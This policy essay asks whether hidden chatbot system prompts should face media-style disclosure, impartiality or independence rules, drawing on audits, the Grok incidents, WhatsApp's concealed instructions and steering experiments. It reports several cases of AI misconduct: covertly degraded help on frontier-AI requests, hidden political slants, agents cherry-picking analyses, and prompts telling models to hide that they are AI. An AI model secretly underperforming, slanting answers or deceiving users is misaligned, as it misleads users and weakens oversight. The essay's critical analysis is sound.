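# Should the hidden instructions behind chatbot answers be regulated like media?

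## What operator instructions are and which media rules could apply

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a computer system that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. The company or public body that runs the chatbot, its operator, shapes the answers by adding written instructions, usually hidden from users, at the start of every conversation. These instructions are called the system prompt. An operator that also built the model has trained it to favour some kinds of answer and avoid others. A bank can use these controls to keep its assistant on banking, but an operator can also use them to slant what people read about taxes or a war.

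Broadcasters and the press have long held comparable power over what the public hears, and law and custom already place duties on them. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2024), argues that generative AI is a continuation of search engines and social media, and that regulators should pursue the same aim for all of them, which is media institutions that people trust and that deserve it. Abiri says the European Union's AI Act looks for measurable risks and so overlooks the part chatbots play in public debate. However, the remedies Abiri proposes come from arguments over social media. They are changes to liability, more competition, duties to protect users' interests, and a say for local communities, and they don't include a broadcaster's duty of impartiality or a newspaper's separation of owner and editor. Even if chatbots are media, which media rules could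 fit them depends on who controls their answers.

### One question, six controls

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in its *Model Spec* (2025). In one example, a user asks, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" OpenAI's approved answer gives the case for higher taxes (revenue, fairness) and the case against (weaker investment, capital moving abroad), and takes no side. Whether a user gets an answer like that depends on six controls.

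After training a model on a large body of text, its maker trains it further to shape its manner, values and refusals. This post-training happens months before the user arrives. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a grading procedure scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The model can learn to stay neutral on taxes if answers that take a side are marked down, or to play down the case for higher taxes if answers that dwell on it are marked down.

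Some makers write down how they want training to make their models behave, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec and Anthropic does in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has the model criticise and revise its own answers against the constitution during training. Both companies ask for balance on contested politics by default. These documents describe intended behaviour, which the models may not yet match. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, that training can lag behind it, and that the document leaves out parts of the training process and some internal policy. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary instructions on particular subjects.

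When the user presses enter, the software sends the model the system prompt, followed by the tax question. A single sentence in that prompt telling the model to set out the main positions on contested political questions, or to favor one of them, will affect every political conversation the chatbot has that day.

Many chatbots run on a model that another company built, and the business customer adds its own prompt. (OpenAI calls these customers developers; Anthropic calls them operators.) OpenAI may also insert system messages that the customer doesn't know about, and the user may not know about either text. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which several parties shape one answer without fully seeing each other's instructions. The customer's prompt matters a good deal for politics because OpenAI lets customers override its default of objectivity.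 In OpenAI's own example, a customer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the chatbot believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a plain no followed by an argument. OpenAI adds that the user may be unaware of the change. The company sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT itself, where it promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

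If the chatbot searches the web before answering, its operator can also influence which sources it uses. There is little public evidence about this control. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a record of the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps, noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 points people who ask about illegal drugs to three named outside websites, which no earlier Claude prompt on record had done. An operator could similarly point people who ask about tax policy to particular think tanks. When Willison questioned the model, it described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic has not published, including rules for web search and citation. The model's own description is the only evidence of what those blocks contain.

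The filter comes last. It is separate software that screens the user's question or the chatbot's answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the release of Claude Fable 5, describes nonpolitical filters that flag requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. The service then either refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model and tells the user about the switch. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes political restrictions that Chinese law requires and that companies apply both in training and through filters on the service.

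A regulator would want to know three things about each control, and the answers vary widely.

| Control | Who holds it | How fast it can change | Readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The model's maker | Slowly, through more training | None in the model; some in the maker's files |
| Behaviour specification | The model's maker | The text at any time; the model only after training | Yes, and often public |
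| System prompt | The model's maker, or whoever runs the chatbot | At once | Yes, but usually secret |
| Business customer's prompt | The customer | At once | Yes, but usually secret |
| Choice of web sources | Whoever sets up the search | Often at once | In part: instructions, but not the ranking of results |
| Filter | Whoever runs the service | Quickly for a list of terms, more slowly for a trained filter | In part |

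Companies can change a chatbot's prompt almost at once. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows that xAI added and removed lines on political content in the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within one week of July 2025. The long passage on song lyrics in Claude's prompt appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. Yearly inspections would miss most of these changes. Specifications change less often, though OpenAI still issued at least three dated versions of its own between February and October 2025.

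### When instructions conflict

With so many parties writing instructions, some will conflict. Makers therefore train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority.

A bank might run a money assistant with this line in its system prompt: "Explain current tax rules. Do not give arguments for changing them." If a customer asks for the best case for a wealth tax, the model follows the bank's instruction over the customer's request. It replies that it can explain how tax works today but cannot help with that request, and it does not say why.

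If the bank's instruction were instead "When tax policy comes up, answer as someone who opposes higher taxes", a customer who asked the neutral question about taxing the wealthy would get a fluent, one-sided answer, with no sign that the bank had requested the slant. This case is harder for a regulator because the answer contains no refusal to notice.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, ranks instructions by source: system, developer, user, then tools such as web search. Under its definition, the model starts with the set of all possible answers and applies the instructions from the highest rank down. Each instruction narrows the set to the answers it permits, unless that would leave none, in which case the model ignores the instruction. Once the bank has forbidden arguments for changing tax rules, no remaining answer makes the case for a wealth tax,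 so the model ignores the customer's request for such an argument.

Anthropic describes a looser ranking. Claude should treat a business customer roughly as an employee treats a manager, and follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The customer may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with. Customers may also switch off balanced treatment of controversial topics, and Anthropic gives the example of a debate-practice app that is explicitly one-sided. It is less clear that this permission should cover the bank's hidden instruction on tax.

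The ranking comes from training, so it can fail. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on one set of conflicts between developers and users, and it scored 83%, or 95% after extra training. A system prompt therefore strongly influences the answer but does not guarantee it. In a review of 287 papers, Neumann and colleagues found that researchers make contradictory claims about what such instructions reliably achieve, and they warn policymakers that regulating the text does not necessarily regulate the behaviour.

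### The same aim, with no sentence to read

Because a prompt is written text, somebody can leak it, a court can order the operator to produce it, or a company can choose to publish it. But an operator that trains its own model can make its answers lean against higher taxes without writing that in the prompt, by rewarding such answers in post-training. The user then reads much the same reply, but the lean is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which contain no sentence stating it.

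Some record probably survives inside the company. For example, Guo and colleagues wrote a short program to grade each of their training tasks, and anyone who read those programs could see what the training rewarded. But outsiders would have to know that such files existed and what to ask for. A company could therefore get around a rule that covers only prompts by deleting an awkward instruction and training the behaviour in. That would take longer and cost more, so it would suit a lasting change but not one that an owner wanted by the evening.

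The best-documented case is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download R1 and run it on their own machines, without DeepSeek's prompts and filters. Yet *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored and found that the censorship passed, though imperfectly, to other models that had learned from R1. A simple change to the prompt got round most of the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, summarising the same study, adds that R1 evaded political questions across languages, and concludes that training is at least part of the cause. A firm that builds on a model that learned from R1 can therefore inherit political refusals that it didn't write and may not know about.

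*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rule in the software around a model binds only that provider's service, while a restriction in the weights goes wherever anyone copies the model. The paper's experiments also show how to look for steering without the text of the instructions. Ten models received political requests that were identical except for the place, and the Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. The gap appeared even among models that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish whether the refusals came from the weights or the surrounding software, or whether Chinese regulation caused them.

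A pattern in a chatbot's answers also does not prove that anyone intended it. Steering means deliberate shaping, and OpenAI concedes that training can teach a model behaviour its makers did not want. A regulator who found that a chatbot leaned against higher taxes would still have to find out whether someone had asked for that, unless the rule covered political leanings regardless of intent.

### Three kinds of media rule

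One kind of media rule, the disclosure rule, requires an organisation to reveal something about how it makes its content. A familiar example is the notice shown to television viewers when a programme contains product placement. A chatbot's operator might have to disclose the chatbot's instructions, the aims of its tuning, its owner or its sponsors, whether to the public, to a regulator or only to an auditor. Such a rule does not restrict the content itself, so an operator could go on slanting its answers as long as it disclosed that it did so.

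An impartiality rule governs content by requiring an organisation to treat contested political matters without favouring a side. Admitting to a slant would not excuse breaking the rule. British broadcasters have such a duty, called "due impartiality", but British newspapers do not and can tell their readers how to vote.

Editorial-independence rules keep owners and governments from dictating particular decisions about content. An owner here means any person, firm or state that controls the operator. For example, a newspaper proprietor might appoint the editor but promise not to tell the editor what to print. The editor could still make the paper as partisan as they liked.

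An instruction can satisfy one of these rules and break another. Suppose the owner of a popular chatbot orders its staff to add "oppose higher taxes" to the system prompt, which is published in full. The operator has met a disclosure rule but broken the other two. If the staff thought of the line themselves, the operator has broken only the impartiality rule. If they instead train the model to oppose higher taxes and leave the line out of the prompt, a disclosure rule that covers only prompts would not reveal the change, but an impartiality rule would still apply to every answer.

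Whether to regulate hidden instructions like media depends on four choices: which rule to apply, to which operators, for which kinds of answer, and who should enforce it. The operators might include a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, a bank's help desk, a party's campaign bot and a government's advice service, and it is far from obvious that they should all have the same duties. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a model's maker is responsible for the post-training of a model used in a customer's product. A duty could cover only answers about contested politics, or also those about facts and product recommendations. It would need some exception for users who ask for a one-sided essay, which OpenAI generally wants its models to write.

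A media regulator, a consumer-protection agency, an independent auditor or the courts could enforce any rules. A broadcasting regulator can play back the same programme that everyone saw, but none of these bodies could do that for a chatbot, because it writes a new answer for each person. Liu and colleagues observe that outsiders can find and count the posts that a social network deletes, whereas only the user who receives a chatbot's refusal sees it.

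## What the hidden instructions say and how they came to light

Most operators keep their system prompts secret, so the public knows them mainly through leaks, company mistakes and the few prompts that companies choose to publish. Most of the known instructions are ordinary protective ones, telling the model to be truthful, guard private data or refuse harmful requests. Some put the company's interests ahead of the user's. A few are political, and the best-documented of those come from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

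### An audit of 88 products

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the system prompts of 88 commercial products, including 37 general-purpose chatbots, 25 coding assistants and nine agents that carry out tasks on their own. The rest are search tools and specialised apps. Successive versions of a chatbot count as separate products, so Claude, ChatGPT and Grok each appear several times.

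The auditors worked instruction by instruction, and most instructions were a single sentence. They gave +1 to an instruction that protects users and −1 to one that works against them, on whichever of these eight dimensions it affected:

- openness about being an AI
- truthfulness
- privacy
- safe use of tools, such as running commands on a user's computer
- users' control over the conversation, and freedom from manipulation
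- refusal of unsafe requests
- prevention of harm, for example to people in distress
- fairness, inclusion and neutrality

The instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" scored −1 on the first dimension. The auditors skipped any instruction that a product needs to work. A party's campaign bot could hardly work without an instruction to argue for the party, so a similar audit would probably skip the most political sentence in its prompt.

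Each prompt went through three rounds of labeling. First, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the prompt once for each dimension and proposed labels, having been told to include anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then accepted, rejected or corrected the proposals and added instructions the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed what remained and kept a −1 only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues required unanimity because a wrong −1 could damage a product's reputation. As a result, a single dissenting expert could keep an instruction from being counted as problematic.

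The final data set has 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones. An instruction that bears on two dimensions counts as two entries. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had one on every dimension. Fourteen of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction.

The 38.6% counts several kinds of problematic instruction, so it is not the share of chatbots with a hidden slant. The most common problems concerned users' control, where 18.2% of products had a problematic instruction. Lin and colleagues trace this to a recurring pattern among coding assistants and agents, whose prompts tell the model to go ahead with its plans without asking the user first. This may be a serious fault in a tool that can delete files, but it has nothing to do with what people read about taxes or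 a war.

Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average length of prompts rose from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective entries per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in the first quarter of 2025, fell to 19% in the third and rose to 29% in the fourth. These figures cover 84 products across five periods, about 17 in each, so one or two products could account for the last rise.

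Lin and colleagues also rank companies. Anthropic comes first, with an average of 62.3 protective entries per product and 0.1 problematic ones. At the other end, Venice, which sells an AI app, had more problematic entries (3.0) than protective ones (2.0). An Anthropic model made the first-round labels, using a template that named the organisation behind each prompt. People could overrule the model, but they saw its proposals first, and Lin and colleagues do not report repeating the exercise with another company's model. The figures for recent chatbots are somewhat reassuring about possible favouritism, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking has 83 protective entries and Claude Opus 4.6 has 81. A more basic problem is that the ranking counts sentences, and a prompt as long as Claude Opus 4.6's, at 102,000 characters, has far more room for protective instructions than a short one.

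The prompts came from six public collections of leaked or disclosed texts. Lin and colleagues asked the people who run the collections how they check authenticity, and compared copies of the same product's prompt across collections. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88 products, and for 22 of those the two copies overlapped by more than 70%. Each of the other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection. They concede that they cannot confirm that any text matches what a company was running, and that products with better-guarded prompts may be missing.

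They also set aside 29 instructions from 15 products as a "gray area", which the experts found risky but not clearly wrong. Some of these encourage the model to pass as human, some foster emotional attachment ("Never end or suggest ending the conversation"), and some let users switch off the default protections. The last group includes the political instructions. Some of those tell the model to avoid "woke" answers, while others have it declare that it can argue for or against any position on the political spectrum, including extreme ones. Lin and colleagues regard the political instructions as deliberate choices to make a product stand out, and group them with permissions for sexual or offensive content.

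Grouping them this way is awkward for the question of media rules. An instruction to avoid "woke" answers favours a side, while a promise to argue any side on request doesn't, so an impartiality rule would treat the two very differently. The paper gives no separate count of either, so the evidence on political steering comes from individual cases, and most of it concerns Grok.

### Grok's political instructions

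In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users of the social network X noticed from Grok's answers that it had a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which a user asked who spread the most disinformation on X and what instructions Grok was following. The reply called Musk "a notable contender" and disclosed the instruction, so it had not fully worked.

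xAI's explanation came from Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reports, Babuschkin said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and Euronews confirmed that it had gone. Babuschkin counted the affair as a success for openness, since xAI let users see the prompt. That is fair as far as it goes. But a single employee had been able to add a line protecting the company's owner and the US president, and it was outsiders who caught it.

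The second episode began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then started raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's required review of prompt changes. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI never named the person who made it.

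xAI also did not release the text of the change. When users asked Grok about it, Grok replied that its prompt told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports this reply but warns that chatbots do not reliably describe their own instructions. In the same week, Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) says that xAI had not made clear whether the same change was responsible.

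xAI promised three remedies: a stricter review of prompt changes, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company said that the public could then comment on every change. The first real test of that promise came within two months.

Over the holiday weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's public prompt. Czopek (2025) reports that the new version instructed Grok to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. It also instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and added that there was no need to repeat this to the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) covered users' complaints on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Anyone could read the new lines because of the publication policy.

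On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI said it had found the lines responsible through experiments, including ablations, which involve removing parts to see whether the behaviour stops. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to reply like a human.

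Willison (2026) checked the public repository's history and found that the first of those lines had never appeared there. Readers of the published prompt, including Willison, had reasonably blamed the lines they could see. If xAI's account is right, they blamed the wrong lines, and only xAI could have corrected them. This is the clearest evidence so far that voluntary publication can fail just when people most need it. xAI may not have intended to deceive anyone, since it copied its prompts to the repository by hand.

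Not everyone accepts that the prompt was the cause. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Willison relays Ian Bicking's argument that a small change of prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's training must have been looser. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a post of 12 July in which Musk came close to agreeing. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Babuschkin had stressed in February that Musk had no part in the prompt, but by July Musk was working on it himself.

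The repository does show what xAI did to its published prompt over the following week. Neumann and colleagues reproduce the edits:

| Date (2025) | Edit to the public prompt |
|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI deletes the line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims |
| 12 July | xAI adds a milder version: answers "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated, and Grok is not afraid of "fair and rational criticisms" |
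| 15 July | xAI deletes a line about dry humour and vulgarity, and adds one requiring "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok |

xAI blamed its own update for the July posts. Neumann and colleagues attribute them to "unauthorized changes", but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident.

The final edit added an instruction to address a separate problem. xAI had released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, and users soon noticed that, when asked for an opinion on something like the war in Gaza, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model's reasoning started from the premises that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match their views. xAI did not trace this to any existing instruction. A rule against owners dictating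 answers would not have applied, because there was no order from Musk, even though the chatbot was consulting his views on contested questions.

More Grok prompts came out in August 2025. Lin and colleagues cite instructions for Grok "personas", including one to act as a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that a secret global cabal controls the world. However, they generally found fewer problematic entries in the prompts of later Grok models. The count rose from four in Grok-1 to six in Grok-2, then fell steadily to none in Grok 4, but was two in the later Grok-4.2.

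### Instructions that serve the company

Commercial instructions attract less attention than political ones, although anyone who contacts customer support may encounter them. Some examples in AISPA are meant to hold the user's attention, such as "I never close a conversation with my answer". One requires the model to work personal information into its replies "subtly" and never reveal that it is doing so. Lin and colleagues mention a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison for rewriting the system prompts of an AI companion app so that it would produce banned content for profit.

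The most detailed case of 2026 involves WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. On 8 October the data-deletion company Redact noticed text in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. Redact's founder describes the discovery in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). The company checked all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them. WIRED reported the findings on 19 October, along with WhatsApp's reply.

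One block covered people who had lost their phone or number and so could not delete their account, which WhatsApp allows only from inside the app. It told the chatbot to explain that inactive accounts are deleted after 120 days, or 365 in the United States, and deactivated ones after 30. It also said, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, another block barred the chatbot from citing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". The chatbot could tell the user to see a qualified legal professional.

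The first block left out users' right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or any other competent authority. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe includes this right and that the GDPR guarantees it. So a user could find the information in the policy but perhaps not by asking the assistant that WhatsApp provides for questions.

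WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had made them show up in the pages. It said it wanted its chatbots to concentrate on advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". All the hidden text disappeared between 15 and 18 October, though the Internet Archive still has copies of the pages.

The reply explains the block about lawsuits better than the block about regulators. A company has good reason to stop a chatbot from arguing about its liability with someone threatening to sue. But telling a locked-out customer that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp does so in its own policy. There may be an innocent reason for the block about regulators, since the page serves people in many countries and a chatbot could send someone to the wrong authority, but WhatsApp has not given that reason.

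Redact sells software for deleting personal data, so it gains from stories like this one. It read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, and nobody has shown that the chatbot obeyed them. Most of the 102 blocks were routine. They clarified commonly confused words or directed questions to the right page, and one protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, also calls most of them mundane. The blocks were tied to particular help pages, so a law requiring WhatsApp to publish one general system prompt might not have covered them.

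### When safety and self-interest mix

A safety instruction can also work against the user and happen to suit the company. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters for cybersecurity and biology worked openly, but a restriction on requests about building frontier AI, such as the systems used to train large models, was hidden. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Claude would still answer such requests, but would deliberately give weaker help without telling the user.

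Anthropic disclosed this practice itself in a paragraph of the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and readers found it within hours. Anthropic estimated that the practice would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Critics thought the company was holding back its rivals. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. By the next day Anthropic had apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the restriction visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) records the change in a note of 11 June.

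Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, which suggests that the restriction did not need to be secret. The reversal was quick because Anthropic had disclosed the practice, though obscurely. A user who received a poor answer could not have known that it was poor on purpose.

### What companies publish of their own accord

Neumann and colleagues write that most developers keep their prompts confidential, and that some tell their models never to reveal them. Anthropic and xAI are the main exceptions among the large companies, and they differ in what they disclose.

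Anthropic publishes dated versions of its constitution and the prompts for its consumer apps, so outsiders can track policy changes. Neumann and colleagues use the published prompts to show that Claude's instructions changed within months from permitting some creative writing about sex or violence to banning graphic content. The archive appears to leave out some instructions, such as those for web search.

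xAI keeps a public repository with prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the Grok account on X. Because it records each edit with its date, outsiders could reconstruct the week of July 2025, but the line that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was absent. Willison urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a prompt changes. After the July posts, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what testing xAI does before it updates Grok, and raised the extra checks that the company had promised in May. xAI published more in July 2026, when users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage. It responded by releasing the tool's entire code, prompts included. One of those prompts tells the model not to reveal its contents to the user, though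 anybody can now look it up.

OpenAI's main publication is the Model Spec, which covers more than a prompt does but doesn't give the exact words that ChatGPT receives on a given day. For ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, Lin and colleagues had to work from prompt collections that outsiders maintain. At Meta, even the internal rules on acceptable behaviour became public through a leak, in August 2025. They had allowed its chatbot personas to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

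AI companies that publish their own prompts still leave out the ones their business customers write. The bank's prompt, with its hidden line about taxes, appears in neither Anthropic's archive nor xAI's repository, and only the bank could publish it.

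## How far instructions change answers and users' decisions

A prompt shows what an operator asked its chatbot to do, but it affects the public only if the chatbot follows it and the answers change what people think or do. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly in separate experiments. Instructions can clearly change answers, though often not in the way their wording suggests. In experiments, people who talk to a steered chatbot tend to shift toward the position it favors, at least for a while.

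### From instruction to answer

An instruction can change answers on subjects it doesn't mention. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists or Christians. They had each model describe all 50 groups to every kind of user, in about 200 words per group. In one condition they put the user's identity in the system prompt, where an operator would put it, and in another the user stated it in the conversation.

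Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no instructions about centrists, but its description of them changed when the system prompt identified the user's politics. It wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the prompt identified the user as a socialist, and that they "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand" when the prompt identified the user as a nationalist. When users instead introduced themselves as socialists or nationalists in their own messages, the model gave both groups much the same neutral description of centrists as people who draw on both left and right.

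To measure this, the researchers had a separate program score each description for negative sentiment. The bias for each group is its highest score across all audiences minus its lowest. They averaged this over the 50 groups, so a larger figure means sentiment varied more with the audience. Moving the identity from the user's message to the system prompt raised the figure for five of the six models, including by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It made no real difference for GPT-4o mini. Within each company's pair of models, the larger one showed the bigger increase.

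In a second test, the models ranked four cases for a scarce resource, such as an organ transplant, in 40 scenarios. An identity in the system prompt generally moved the rankings further from the model's usual order than the same identity in the user's message. But when the text only hinted at the identity through the person's tastes and habits, the three larger models showed the opposite pattern.

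The comparison has a flaw, because the system-prompt version also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's version did not. Some of the gap may come from that sentence rather than from putting the identity in the system prompt, since a model that disparages centrists to a socialist could be obeying it. The experiment is still good evidence that one vague sentence and a label can produce opposite political descriptions for two users, even though a regulator who read that prompt would find nothing in it about centrists.

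In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed researchers' contradictory claims about prompts and sorted them into eight goals, six about the AI system and two about the prompts themselves.

| Goal | Some papers report | Other papers report |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with stated values | Writing the values down reduces unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values more reliably than ones users define |
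| Ease of control | Developers can change behaviour at once by editing the text | Even people who can read a prompt have to guess at its effects |
| Adapting to a role or subject | Prompts can set a role and apply a company's policy | Roles have little effect, or a largely random one |
| Performance | Detailed prompts raise accuracy | Prompts make no measurable difference, and long ones slow the system |
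| Stability | Ranking the instructions keeps behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow a lower-ranked instruction more reliably |
| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | Attackers can extract prompts or use them to defeat safeguards |
| Writing prompts | Longer, more specific prompts work best | Shorter prompts work better |
| Auditing prompts | Standard tests and good records make them traceable | Effects vary by model, and frequent edits hide which version was in use |

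Some of these conflicts may arise because the papers date from 2022 to 2025, when models became much better at following instructions. The review did not track how the claims changed over that period, and reports of a failure in a 2022 model and a success in a 2025 one can both be correct. So the review doesn't show that current chatbots ignore their prompts, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-5-Mini suggest that they usually don't. Neumann and colleagues argue that better models will not close the gap, because a prompt only represents what its writer intended. That seems right about side effects, which *Position is Power* found were larger in larger models. It is less convincing about a plain order such as "oppose higher taxes", which a more obedient model will presumably follow more closely.

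The effect of an instruction is hard to predict, even with capable systems. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two AI agents analysing data to pick, from among defensible methods, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The estimates hardly moved. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping margins of error. Yet the first agent reversed its written verdict on the hypothesis, so anyone who checked only its numbers would have thought the instruction had little effect.

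The other experiment found a much broader effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions when they analysed the same data on the same question, in subjects ranging from political science to biology. The agents tried different kinds of analysis and tended to select the ones that agreed with their assigned belief.

The choice of model can matter more than the instruction. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had an AI agent trade it for them. The company then re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. An operator may therefore change its chatbot's behaviour by replacing the model, even if the prompt stays the same.

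A computer program runs the same way each time, but how a language model follows an instruction like "be balanced" depends on its training, the other instructions and their order, and the length of the conversation. To learn how the bank's line about opposing higher taxes affects answers, an investigator would have to ask the chatbot many tax questions with and without the line and compare the results.

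Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion," in which an operator publishes a prompt that appears to meet a principle but the chatbot behaves differently. The published prompt is still useful as evidence of what the operator wanted, which testing the chatbot's answers cannot provide.

### Analysts with a secretly steered assistant

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The company tested this assumption in a randomized trial that it published in October 2026. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes how 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to study whether an advice service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. The analysts had to recommend either expanding the service or ending it.

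The work involved four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measuring productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- comparing the farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or comparing how productivity changed over time
- assessing all the cooperative's farms or only those that had enrolled
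- counting each farm equally or giving more weight to those that produced more

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, received this instruction in a hidden system prompt. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains that the prompt also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The agent argued for one option without deceiving anyone about the evidence, but it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

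The agent offered only honest arguments, yet across the four method choices the analysts chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This means an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Part of the explanation is that many of the analysts probably had no view to begin with. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the effect did not reliably vary with research experience, education or trust in AI.

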